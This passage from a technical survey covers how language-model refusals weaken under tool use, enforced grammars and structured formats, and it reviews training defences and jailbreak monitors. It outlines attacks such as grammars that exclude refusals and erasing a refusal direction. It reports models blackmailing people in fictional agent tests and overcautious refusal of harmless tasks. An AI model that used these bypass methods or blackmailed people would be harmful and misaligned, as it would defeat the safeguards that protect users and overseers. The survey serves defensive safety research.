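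Using tools can also make models less likely to refuse after a call. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, including proprietary ones, on three safety benchmarks. The models failed to refuse harmful requests more often when they used tools than when they didn't. According to the paper, this happens partly because the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and partly because the model concentrates on reporting what the tools found. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals.

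## Training models to stay safe in other formats

Tests on finished models can show that refusals weaken in a new format, but researchers have to change the training to find out how far safety learned in one format carries over to another. If training on prose refusals also made a model safer when it writes code, developers would need few safety examples in other formats. Otherwise, they might need examples for every format a product supports.

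### Fine-tuning on harmless lists and poems

Xiao and colleagues tested how fine-tuning a model on harmless data in one style affects its safety when harmful requests use that style. They took 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection for training chatbots, leaving out any about lists or poems. GPT-4o reduced each instruction to its core, and the researchers added a request for a list or a poem at the beginning or end. For example, "Explain the role of analytics in marketing" became a request for a list explaining that role. GPT-4o also wrote the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the data and tested them on the 2,134 harmful requests from the 36-model comparison, restyled in the same ways.

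Fine-tuning on every version made the model less safe, a known side effect of fine-tuning even on harmless data. The attack success rate rose most when a harmful request asked for the style used in fine-tuning. Training on lists reduced safety the most overall and also weakened refusals in other styles, while training on the original, varied wording reduced it the least. Mixing in instructions that didn't request a style removed much of the increase in attack success.

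The model had apparently linked compliance to the kind of answer requested rather than to certain opening words. When the researchers paraphrased the list requests so that they shared no opening words with the training data, the attack success rate still rose significantly. It rose much less for requests that shared only the word "Create". Heavy fine-tuning on harmless JSON could plausibly create the same link, but the study did not test JSON.

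### Safety examples in a matching style

Xiao and colleagues propose SafeStyle, a defence that adds 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the fine-tuning data. These requests are rewritten to ask for the same style as the harmless examples. The researchers compared SafeStyle with five other defences on three models and six styles, using 10,000 harmless examples per style. The table shows the percentage-point change in Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate when the harmful requests matched the training style.

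| Defence | List | Code | Poem | Legal document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +36.0 | +39.4 | +56.7 |
| Ordinary safety examples | −3.2 | −1.7 | +16.6 | +9.6 |
| Safety examples paraphrased to resemble the training data | −2.2 | −2.4 | +22.4 | +8.6 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt after training | +2.0 | −4.0 | +11.2 | +31.0 |
| Freezing the layers most relevant to safety | +15.5 | +24.9 | +25.3 | +31.8 |
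| Limiting changes to the opening tokens | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −6.5 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −8.4 | −1.5 | −8.6 |

SafeStyle did best in all four columns. Ordinary safety examples were almost as good for lists and prevented any increase for code, but they failed for poems and legal documents. Safety training can therefore carry over to styles missing from its examples, but whether it does depends on the style.

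Qi, Panda and colleagues' method of limiting changes to the opening tokens also worked well on Llama, as their account of shallow safety training would predict. It was less reliable on other models. On Gemma 3 12B, the attack success rate for Shakespearean English rose by 26.7 points. The method also ranked last of the seven options, on average, for how well the models learned the intended style, while SafeStyle ranked fourth.

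Matching the safety examples to the training data mattered much less when that data contained many styles. On Dolly-15K, a real collection of instructions, fine-tuning without a defence raised the attack success rate by 29.5 to 41.6 points, depending on the model. Ordinary safety examples eliminated the increase in all three models, and SafeStyle improved on them by less than one point. A developer who fine-tunes on one narrow format has more reason to match the safety examples to it. In all these tests, though, the model could still refuse in prose.

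### CodeShield: teaching a model to prefer harmless code

When an enforced grammar prevents a model from writing prose, the model needs something else safe to write. CodeShield, the defence that Zhang and colleagues developed against their CodeSpear attack, teaches a model to fall back on "honeypot code", which is valid and harmless but unrelated to the request. The term is borrowed from the decoys used in computer security.

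The researchers assembled 2,000 malicious prompts. For each one they collected a prose refusal, five random snippets from a public code collection and a harmful program that the model itself had written under a grammar. They then ranked the answers:

$$y_{\text{refusal}} \succ y_{\text{harmless code}}, \qquad y_{\text{harmless code}} \succ y_{\text{harmful code}}.$$

Each snippet appears in two pairs, once as the worse answer and once as the better one, which gives 20,000 pairs. The model learns from them through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

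$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(p,y^+) - s(p,y^-)\big)\right], \qquad s(p,y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}.$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the better answer, $y^-$ the worse one and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between zero and one. The score $s$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the trained model $P_\theta$ than under the original $P_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its scale. Before training, both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22.

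Training on prose refusals alone could leave the model's behaviour under a grammar unchanged. Let $h$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the model freely writes harmful code and harmless code. If we ignore the distortion from masking tokens one at a time, the probability of harmful code under the grammar is

$$\frac{h}{h+b}.$$

Suppose a model refuses half the time, writes harmful code 40% of the time and writes harmless code 10% of the time. A grammar that excludes refusals would raise its rate of harmful code to 80%. If training then raised refusals to 95% and reduced harmful code to 4% and harmless code to 1%, the model would write harmful code a tenth as often in free text, but still 80% of the time under the grammar. CodeShield's pairs of harmless and harmful code directly target the ratio between the two.

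### How far prose-only training carries over

Zhang and colleagues compared CodeShield with a version of the training that left out the harmless code, so each pair contained only a prose refusal and a harmful program. The table shows attack success rates averaged over two sets of malicious-code requests.

| Model | Decoding | Original | Prose-only training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Free | 28.36% | 5.41% | 2.08% |
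| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Grammar | 83.11% | 77.39% | 5.57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Free | 71.88% | 34.33% | 22.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammar | 84.28% | 45.53% | 5.61% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Free | 54.46% | 9.52% | 4.82% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Grammar | 66.74% | 46.64% | 7.87% |

Prose-only training reduced attack success rates less under the grammar than in free text, but the gap varied by model. The rate fell by 81% in free text and 7% under the grammar for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by 83% and 30% for LLaMA3-8B, and by 52% and 46% for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper concludes that prose-only training fails once a model can no longer refuse in prose. This describes Qwen2.5-Coder-7B well, but Qwen2.5-7B kept most of the benefit under the grammar.

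The benefit carried over best in the model that had complied most often before training, and worst in the one that had complied least. If a model already refuses often, it can meet the training objective mostly by refusing more firmly. A model that usually complies may have to become less likely to write harmful code at all, which also helps when a grammar constrains its output. But with only three models, the pattern could be a coincidence.

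CodeShield reduced the attack success rate under the grammar to below 8% in all three models, and the stricter malicious rate fell to between 1.9% and 3.3%. Qwen2.5-7B ended up safer under the grammar than in free text, where it still produced harmful output for 22.6% of requests. CodeShield's pairs never compare a refusal with harmful code, which may explain why the model learned the fallback better than the refusal.

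### Costs and an adaptive attacker

Zhang and colleagues measured CodeShield's effect on ordinary programming with two sets of exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The average share of exercises solved at the first attempt changed from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53.7% to 46.9% for LLaMA3-8B. LLaMA3-8B's loss of almost seven points is substantial, though the researchers call the decline acceptable. All three models scored lower after prose-only training than after CodeShield, so the preference for harmless code is probably not the main cause of the decline.

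A legitimate request for a network scanner or a test of a company's own defences can resemble a malicious one, and a model trained with CodeShield might answer it with unrelated code. The study did not measure this kind of error.

In another test, an attacker who knew about the defence used a second language model to rewrite the grammar over ten rounds, each time trying to exclude the harmless code that had just appeared. The attack success rate rose in four of six comparisons and fell in two, and it never exceeded 12.64%. The variety of the harmless code seems to have helped, because an attacker cannot ban every structure the harmless code uses without also banning structures that malware needs. The test probably understates the risk, because it counted only the final round's answer and a real attacker would keep the best of the ten.

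The reported tests of CodeShield also used Python grammars. It is still unknown whether a model that learned to fall back on harmless Python would do something equally safe in Java, a JSON schema or a tool call.

### Is unrelated code an honest answer?

Unrelated code is a good outcome when the person asking is an attacker, but it may leave an honest developer worse off than a refusal would. Suppose a security company enforces a Python grammar and the model mistakes a legitimate request for an attack. The company receives a valid program that runs without an error but does something other than what was requested. A programmer would probably notice, but software that checks only the syntax would accept it, and the log would not show that the model had declined.

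Harmless code with a comment explaining the refusal would be more honest than unrelated code without one. Zhang and colleagues decided against training a fixed response of this kind because an attacker could forbid comments as easily as `pass` statements. That is a good reason not to rely on comments alone, but the ranking could include both options. The model would prefer a prose refusal, then harmless code with an explanation, then unrelated code, and harmful code last. Developers using a standard grammar would then see the explanation, and mostly people who had tampered with the grammar would get the unrelated code. The researchers did not test such a ranking or check whether training a model to substitute a different program without comment makes it do so in other situations.

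### Safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training, by contrast, rewards a model for explaining why it won't fully comply. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies a safety score $s$ by a helpfulness score $h$, both between zero and one:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A detailed but seriously harmful answer earns nothing because its safety score is zero. An unrelated program might be safe, but it would earn little because it doesn't help. The helpfulness score also gives credit for safe alternatives and for transparent, well-reasoned refusals. Where the format allows it, a model trained this way should therefore prefer a refusal with an explanation to CodeShield's decoys.

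Yuan and colleagues tested two models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. One was trained for safe completion and the other to refuse, but their training was otherwise alike. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was ambiguous and about equally safe when it was clearly malicious. Human reviewers, who saw a separate sample, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

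These experiments did not vary the output format. In principle, a reward based on the output could apply to programs as well as prose, but the model would still need training on both. GPT-5 was trained with this kind of reward and was still vulnerable to CodeSpear. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more conservatively keeps the refusal and adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

The reward also depends only on the prompt and the final response. An agent can cause harm in an earlier tool call and then finish with a safe message, so training an agent requires also judging the steps before the final response.

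### Training refusals in tool use

One approach trains the model on harmful requests together with the tools it could use to carry them out. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote such requests from 240 general patterns of action, each a plausible sequence of steps such as searching the web and then managing files. They also wrote harmless requests from the same patterns, which should make a model less likely to learn to refuse every request that involves certain tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku generated the refusals, and Mistral Large generated the successful tool runs.

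The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 18,749 examples and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused: before | After | Harmless tasks refused: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

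When the researchers left the harmful requests out of Qwen's training data, most of the improvement disappeared, so training on harmless tool use alone was not enough. They did not test training with the same number of refusals in ordinary chat, which would have shown whether the tools were necessary. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy's results with plain-text refusals suggest that chat refusals would have helped somewhat.

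*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a method that makes refusal a tool call, using a function that ends the task and records a reason. The model can also write a short safety check before acting. During training, the model attempts each task four times, and a judge compares every pair of attempts, including the intermediate tool calls. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for a tie, and smaller terms in the reward penalise malformed or long-winded output. The comparisons can separate four attempts that a pass-or-fail judge would label the same, and the model would learn nothing from four identical labels.

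The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B refused 74% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks before training and 87% after. Phi-4 had been overcautious, and its refusals fell from 94% to 88% on harmful tasks and from 43% to 19% on harmless ones. Qwen's improvement is uncertain, because six further training runs produced refusal rates between 75% and 94%. The safety check seems to matter, since the trained Qwen model refused only 59% of the harmful tasks in a single run without it.

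Much of the benefit may come from offering the refusal tool and the safety check, without any training. When Agarwal and colleagues added both to GPT-4o and GPT-5, measured refusal rates rose from zero to 92% and 91%, but the models also began to refuse 19% and 24% of harmless tasks. The rise in refusals overstates the safety gain for GPT-5, whose average harm score on a scale from zero to one fell only from 0.11 to 0.06. GPT-5 must already have been avoiding or failing at most of the harmful work in ways the refusal measure did not count. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which sometimes wrote safety checks in this study, refused far more often than the 21.6% *AgentAlign* reports for the same model. The prompt and the refusal tool could explain much of that difference too.

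*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the reinforcement learning that taught Anthropic's Claude 4 production models to avoid harm took place in chats without tools. The models then sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests where they acted as agents, which the researchers blame mainly on gaps in the safety training. The researchers later added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the training chats but left the users' requests unchanged. Behaviour in agent tests then improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. Because the system prompts changed too, the tools may explain only part of this effect.

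The same study also found that training in chat can carry over well to tool use. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives well-reasoned advice. These conversations contained no tool calls, but they reduced misconduct in the agent tests from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples that closely resembled the tests, but paid less attention to the reasons for behaving well, reduced it only to 15%. Without the step that rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate was 19%. The quality of the reasoning in the examples therefore mattered more than whether they included tools. However, the tests measured whether Claude would misbehave in pursuit of its assigned goals, and refusing a user's harmful request may not carry over as easily.

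## Signals in activations and token probabilities

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still monitor it while it answers. A monitor with access to the model can read its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text) and the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Both are available before a tool runs or anyone receives a formatted answer. But researchers developed most of these signals on prose, and a format requirement that weakens refusals may also weaken the signals.

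### How researchers compute a refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each group. At a given layer and token position, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, usually rescaled to length one:

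$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The projection of a prompt with activation $h$ is the product $\hat{r} \cdot h$, a number that measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\hat{r}$ = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average projects to 5.8 and the harmless average to 0.8. A new prompt with activation (3, 1) projects to 3.0, a little closer to the harmless average.

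To check that the direction mattered, Arditi and colleagues erased it by subtracting each activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}.$$

With the direction removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga. A permanent edit to the model's parameters raised Qwen 7B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.0% to 79.2%. After the edit, Llama-2 7B's rate rose from zero to 22.6% with its default system prompt, and was 79.9% without that prompt.

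### The signal when tools are available

*Behavior Beyond Text*, the study that introduced conditioned divergence, applied the method to five open models. It computed each model's direction from chat prompts without tools, then compared the projections of 96 matched harmful requests onto that direction with and without tools. The projection fell significantly in four models and hardly changed in Llama.

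Within the tool runs, a lower projection also predicted an unsafe call. The study measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run has a lower projection than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Model | Projection with tools | AUC | Unsafe calls reversed by restoring it | Reversed because the model made no call |
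|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Lower | 0.81 | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | Lower | 0.76 | 20% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | Lower | 0.77 | 34% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Lower | 0.79 | 90% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No clear change | 0.86 | 13% | 9% |

Llama had the highest AUC even though tools did not lower its average projection. A monitor can therefore work without an overall drop in the projection, as long as the projection differs between safe and unsafe requests.

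An AUC of about 0.8 is useful but too low for the projection to be a monitor's only signal. If the projections followed bell curves of equal width in safe and unsafe runs, a threshold that flagged 5% of safe runs would catch only about a third of the unsafe ones.

### Why a useful predictor can be a poor control

The last two columns of the table come from activation patching, in which researchers overwrite part of a model's internal state during a run. Here they reset the projection in the tool run to its value in the matching chat run. In the two-number example, if the same request projected to 4.5 in chat and 3.0 with tools, patching would add 1.5 times $\hat{r}$ and leave everything else unchanged.

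Restoring the signal left most unsafe calls in place in every model except Gemma, whose result rests on only about 39 unsafe calls. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Patching therefore sometimes stopped a model from making a call but seldom led it to make a safer one. Llama's low figure is unsurprising because its projection had barely fallen, leaving little to restore.

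A signal can predict an action without being its main cause. Suppose a model interprets a request as routine office work, which both lowers the refusal signal and makes a tool call more likely. The low signal would predict the call, but raising it would not change how the model had interpreted the request. A single refusal direction may also capture only part of the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of its test sets, and a patch along one direction would not change any others.

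Steering, which pushes the signal beyond its normal level, reduced unsafe calls further but also suppressed legitimate tool use. The table shows settings at which the output remained coherent.

| Model | Steering | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Any tool call on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Medium | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B | Weak | 27% → 17% | 51% → 52% |
| Mistral-7B | Medium | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% |
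| Command-R-7B | Weak | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Weak | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Weak | 52% → 36% | 93% → 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Medium | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% |

Weak steering left most of Mistral's unsafe calls in place, although the trade-off looks favourable. With steering, Command-R's refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 18%. Using the signal to choose which calls a person or a second model should review seems more promising, because the signal only has to correlate with unsafe calls and the review doesn't change the model's behaviour.

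Internal interventions can work better in other settings. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studied requests that a large model refused when the user stated a proposition, but not when the user first asked about it and then affirmed it. Intervening on the internal difference that remained between the two versions restored the refusal in 12 of 13 cases. The researchers computed this difference separately for each case, which may explain why the intervention worked better than using one direction for all requests. The experiment changed the wording of prompts but not the output form, and the researchers had selected the 13 cases for their mismatch.

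### Failed checks on the direction

The direction in *Behavior Beyond Text* failed several of the checks that Arditi and colleagues had used to justify theirs. Erasing it should make a model refuse less. In chat, erasing it reduced refusals of harmful requests in Command-R (from 68% to 33%), Mistral (49% to 33%) and Llama (71% to 59%), but increased them in Qwen (78% to 94%) and Gemma (66% to 100%). Gemma was tested with a modified procedure because the standard one produced gibberish. Adding the direction at its natural strength made Qwen refuse 33% of harmless requests and Llama 24%, had almost no effect on Mistral or Gemma, and caused half of Command-R's outputs to break down.

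Another check is whether erasing the direction changes the model's output on harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues required the KL divergence between next-token probabilities with and without the direction to be below 0.1. Only Command-R met this limit, at 0.04, while Gemma reached 11.3. In Mistral and Gemma, no layer that the researchers considered would have met it.

A control experiment gives another reason to doubt the result for Llama. Erasing the supposed refusal direction cut refusals only from 69% to 62%, while erasing the direction of Llama's average activation, which has no particular connection with harm, cut them to 34%. Erasing a random direction left them unchanged, as expected. The small drop from erasing the supposed refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that this direction controls refusals.

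The choice of layer may partly explain this result. The study automatically picked the layer with the largest gap between average activations for harmful and harmless inputs, which in every model was 81% to 84% of the way through the network. Activations tend to grow in later layers, so a large gap need not identify the layer that determines whether the model refuses. Earlier layers may already have largely determined that.

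The failed checks matter less for the direction's value as a predictor, because the AUC does not depend on causation, but they do make the name "refusal direction" doubtful. The researchers computed the direction by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, so it partly measures harmfulness. A second direction, computed by contrasting harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered, was similar but not identical, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 (1 would mean the same direction).

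Whether one direction works for both chat and tool use also varies by model. When the researchers recomputed the direction from prompts with tools, it closely resembled the chat version in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma (0.74 to 0.80) but not in Command-R (0.39) or Llama (0.21). A monitor for tool use should probably use a direction computed from runs with tools.

### When the answer must be a single letter

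In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of signal when the prompt requested a format. They compared 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking from the WMDP benchmark with open-ended versions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they mostly refused in open-ended form. Their multiple-choice accuracy on those questions was about the same as on the rest.

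For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended format and 0.035 to 0.038 with answer options. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. A monitor with a threshold set on chat prompts would therefore classify these hazardous questions as harmless when they included answer options. The difference was much smaller in Qwen, and the samples were small.

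The researchers also estimated token probabilities at each layer. In the open-ended format, the probability of a token that opens a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11 of Llama's 32. In the multiple-choice format, that probability stayed near zero, while the correct letter's probability jumped between layers 15 and 18. The instruction to answer with a letter caused this suppression wherever it appeared in the prompt.

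To test whether choosing an answer letter competes with refusing, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of a refusal opening rose from under 1% to about 5%, and the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. These results support the idea that choosing an answer suppresses refusal, but most of the refusal did not return, and the effect was weaker in Qwen.

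### Detectors that read the first token probabilities

Token probabilities are easier to obtain than activations, and some commercial services have returned a few of them with each answer. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models usually have one or two strong candidates for the first token of an answer to a harmless prompt, while successful jailbreaks tended to spread the probability over more candidates. The paper's detector takes the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions, converts these 250 values to negative logarithms, and passes them to a classifier trained on attacks and harmless prompts.

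On Llama 2, the detector caught at least 99.75% of two kinds of automated attack and flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna 13B, it caught between 79% and 99% of four kinds of attack but flagged about 12% of harmless prompts. OpenAI's models returned only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers used 25 positions for them instead. The detector caught 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 (based on only 40 attacks) and 91% on GPT-4o mini, and it flagged 10% to 13% of harmless prompts.

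Free Jailbreak Detection, which Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, proposed, uses only the probability of the most likely first token. It flags a prompt when this confidence is low. Two adjustments widen the gap between attacks and harmless prompts. One is a short instruction before the prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant." The other divides the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities:

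$$P = \max_v \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_w \exp(z_w/\tau)}.$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. Changing the temperature can change which of two prompts the model appears more confident on. With logits of 10, 9 and 1, the top token's probability falls from 73% at temperature 1 to 62% at temperature 2. With logits of 10, 8 and 8, it falls further, from 79% to 58%, because the alternatives are more evenly matched.

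In the main tests on six open models, the full Free Jailbreak Detection method's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. Confidence without the added instruction was unreliable. Against the automated attack AutoDAN, its AUC was 0.89 on Llama 2 13B but 0.047 on Vicuna 13B, where the jailbreaks produced more confident answers than the harmless prompts did. Single-pass Detection caught 96% of AutoDAN attacks on the same model, probably because its classifier learns from examples which way the probabilities shift. An attacker who knew about Free Jailbreak Detection and had full access to the model reduced its AUC to 0.48, no better than guessing.

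Neither method's main tests required JSON, a grammar or a tool call, and there is good reason to expect these formats to cause problems. When a model responds in JSON, it puts nearly all its probability on an opening brace, whether or not the request is harmless. The next few tokens may be the first field name, which the schema fixes. A detector that uses the first five tokens would then get much the same numbers for every request. It might do better using the first position where the format doesn't determine the token, such as the start of a free-text field, but it would need new training data.

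### Detectors that read hidden states

Hidden states (a model's internal activations) contain more information than first-token probabilities, and a classifier can learn from many directions in them at once. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) summarised each prompt's hidden states in 20 numbers per layer. A simple classifier using these numbers could reliably separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts in all eight models tested.

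They then used the classifier to intervene in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training. The model skipped any layer where the classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved 94 of 100 harmless answers. Truncated or incoherent text counted as a successful defence, so the result partly measures how often skipping layers broke the model. The study reports no counts for the model with all its layers, so some of the 78 jailbreaks might have failed anyway. It did not test structured outputs, but most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were role-play prompts that repeatedly imposed an identity, a tone and a format, including fixed speaker labels.

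In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a prompt asks for from how it presents the request. They trained a small network on prompts that shared a goal but differed in framing, or the reverse. Their detector, FrameShield, learns what harmless framings look like and flags prompts that deviate from them. The better of its two versions was right 74% to 94% of the time across eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector, JBShield.

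In that study, framing means how the prompt is worded, for example as a film script or a friend's request for advice, not the format of the answer. A detector of unusual framing might flag an attack written as a database query, but it might equally flag an honest developer's long schema. To avoid such false positives, the detector's sample of about 1,200 harmless prompts would have to include many ordinary format requirements.

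The closest approach to a test with structured outputs involves a different type of model. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in many positions in parallel over several steps. It therefore has hidden states for the whole answer before it has chosen a single word. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained one classifier on the hidden states of the prompt and another on those of the blank answer. Their detector, ReFuse, rejects a request when a weighted average of the two scores,

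$$s = \lambda\,p_{\text{prompt}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{answer}},$$

reaches a threshold.

On LLaDA-8B, ReFuse reduced the average success rate of nine types of harmful prompt from 63.3% to 3.3%. The prompt classifier alone reduced it to 11.3%. Refusals of ordinary harmless tasks stayed below 1%, but refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 12.2% to 15.6%.

Two of the attacks resemble format requirements. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and wraps it in code, a table or a story. ReFuse reduced ReNeLLM's success rate from 100% to 14.4% on LLaDA-8B, but only to 87.2% on another diffusion model, Dream-7B. The published figures do not separate code and tables from stories. DIJA gives the model fixed text with blanks to fill in. On LLaDA-8B, it succeeded 63.4% of the time against the prompt classifier alone, but only 6.3% against the answer classifier alone. A classifier can evidently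 use the answer's hidden states to detect harm that a template hides in the prompt. Ordinary language models write one token at a time, so they have no such states to read in advance. The study did not test JSON schemas or tool calls.

The answer classifier appears to detect harm more than refusal. Its median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.008 for harmless requests that the model refused. This could be an advantage when models have tools, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that harm remains detectable in that setting even though models refuse less often. A harm detector would still need protection against persistent attackers. When an attacker could see ReFuse's score and revise each request up to nine times, the attack succeeded for 11.1% of harmful goals.

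### The refusal probability that a grammar removes

When an output format is enforced, the model's original probabilities for the forbidden tokens could serve as another signal. The decoder already has these probabilities before it masks the tokens, so recording them would add almost no overhead.

The obvious measure is the total probability removed at each step, or one minus what Reddy and colleagues call the feasible mass. This is a poor sign of harm, because models also like to open harmless answers in prose, with phrases such as "Here is the forecast". Counting only tokens that typically open a refusal may work better:

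$$D_t^{\text{ref}} = \sum_{v \in T_{\text{ref}},\; v \notin A_t} \pi_t(v).$$

Here $\pi_t(v)$ is again the model's own probability for token $v$, and $A_t$ is the set of permitted tokens. The set of refusal tokens, $T_{\text{ref}}$, could come from the procedure in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which collects the first tokens that a model often uses for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. Suppose a grammar requires an opening brace, and two requests produce these first-token probabilities:

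| Request | "Here" | "I" | Opening brace | Total removed | Removed from refusal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 94% | 1% | 5% | 95% | 1% |
| Harmful request | 5% | 90% | 5% | 95% | 90% |

The refusal probability clearly separates the two, but the total is the same for both. The count of permitted tokens in *Decode-Time Grammars* would not separate them either, because it does not account for how likely the model was to choose each token.

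No published study seems to have tested removed refusal probability as a monitor, so its usefulness is an inference. It should work best when an attacker changes only the grammar, as in the attack by Zhang and colleagues, and the model still gives refusal a substantial probability. If the prompt also describes the format, there may be little refusal probability left for the grammar to remove. In Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to answer with a letter brought the refusal probability close to zero without any grammar. A monitor could avoid this problem by running the model on the request again without the format instruction and reading the probabilities of the first few tokens. This would take extra computation and would miss attacks that put the harmful text in the schema.

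Refusals are also hard to recognise from one token. "I" can begin "I can help" as well as "I cannot", and a grammar may block only the second word, so the monitor would have to add up the removed probability over several steps. It would correctly ignore a refusal that the model writes in a permitted text field, because the grammar has not removed it. Reasoning models may have decided whether to comply before the formatted answer begins, so a monitor for them may also have to read the reasoning trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes refusal directions from the whole trace as well as from the end of the prompt.

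A first test could compare the AUC of the two measures on Zhang and colleagues' 502 malicious-code requests and an equal number of harmless programming tasks, all under the same Python grammar. Repeating the test with a description of the format in the prompt would show whether the signal persists in ordinary use. If it does not, it would help little with services such as Anthropic's, which insert such a description automatically.

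## Signals in API responses, schemas and logged actions

Most developers who use a commercial model can inspect the schema they sent, the reply with its few status values, and a log of any tool calls, but not the model's activations. The provider has the same records for all its customers. These records can show that a model or a filter declined a request, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each report this differently, and some refusals don't appear in the status values.

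### How three services report a refusal

A refusal sentence rarely fits a schema, so OpenAI returns it in a separate field called `refusal`. In the newer Responses API, it is a separate item in the reply's content. OpenAI guarantees that a reply will match the schema only if the model doesn't refuse and nothing cuts the answer short. In the sample reply OpenAI published at launch, the `refusal` field contains "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", but the finish reason, which records why the model stopped writing, is "stop", the same as for a normal answer. An application that checks only the finish reason would count this refusal as a success.

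OpenAI uses the finish reason `content_filter` when the service halts output because it contains restricted content, which may leave the JSON incomplete. Monitors benefit from distinguishing this from a refusal, which usually means that the model declined, because a filter stop means that the model had already begun to write something restricted.

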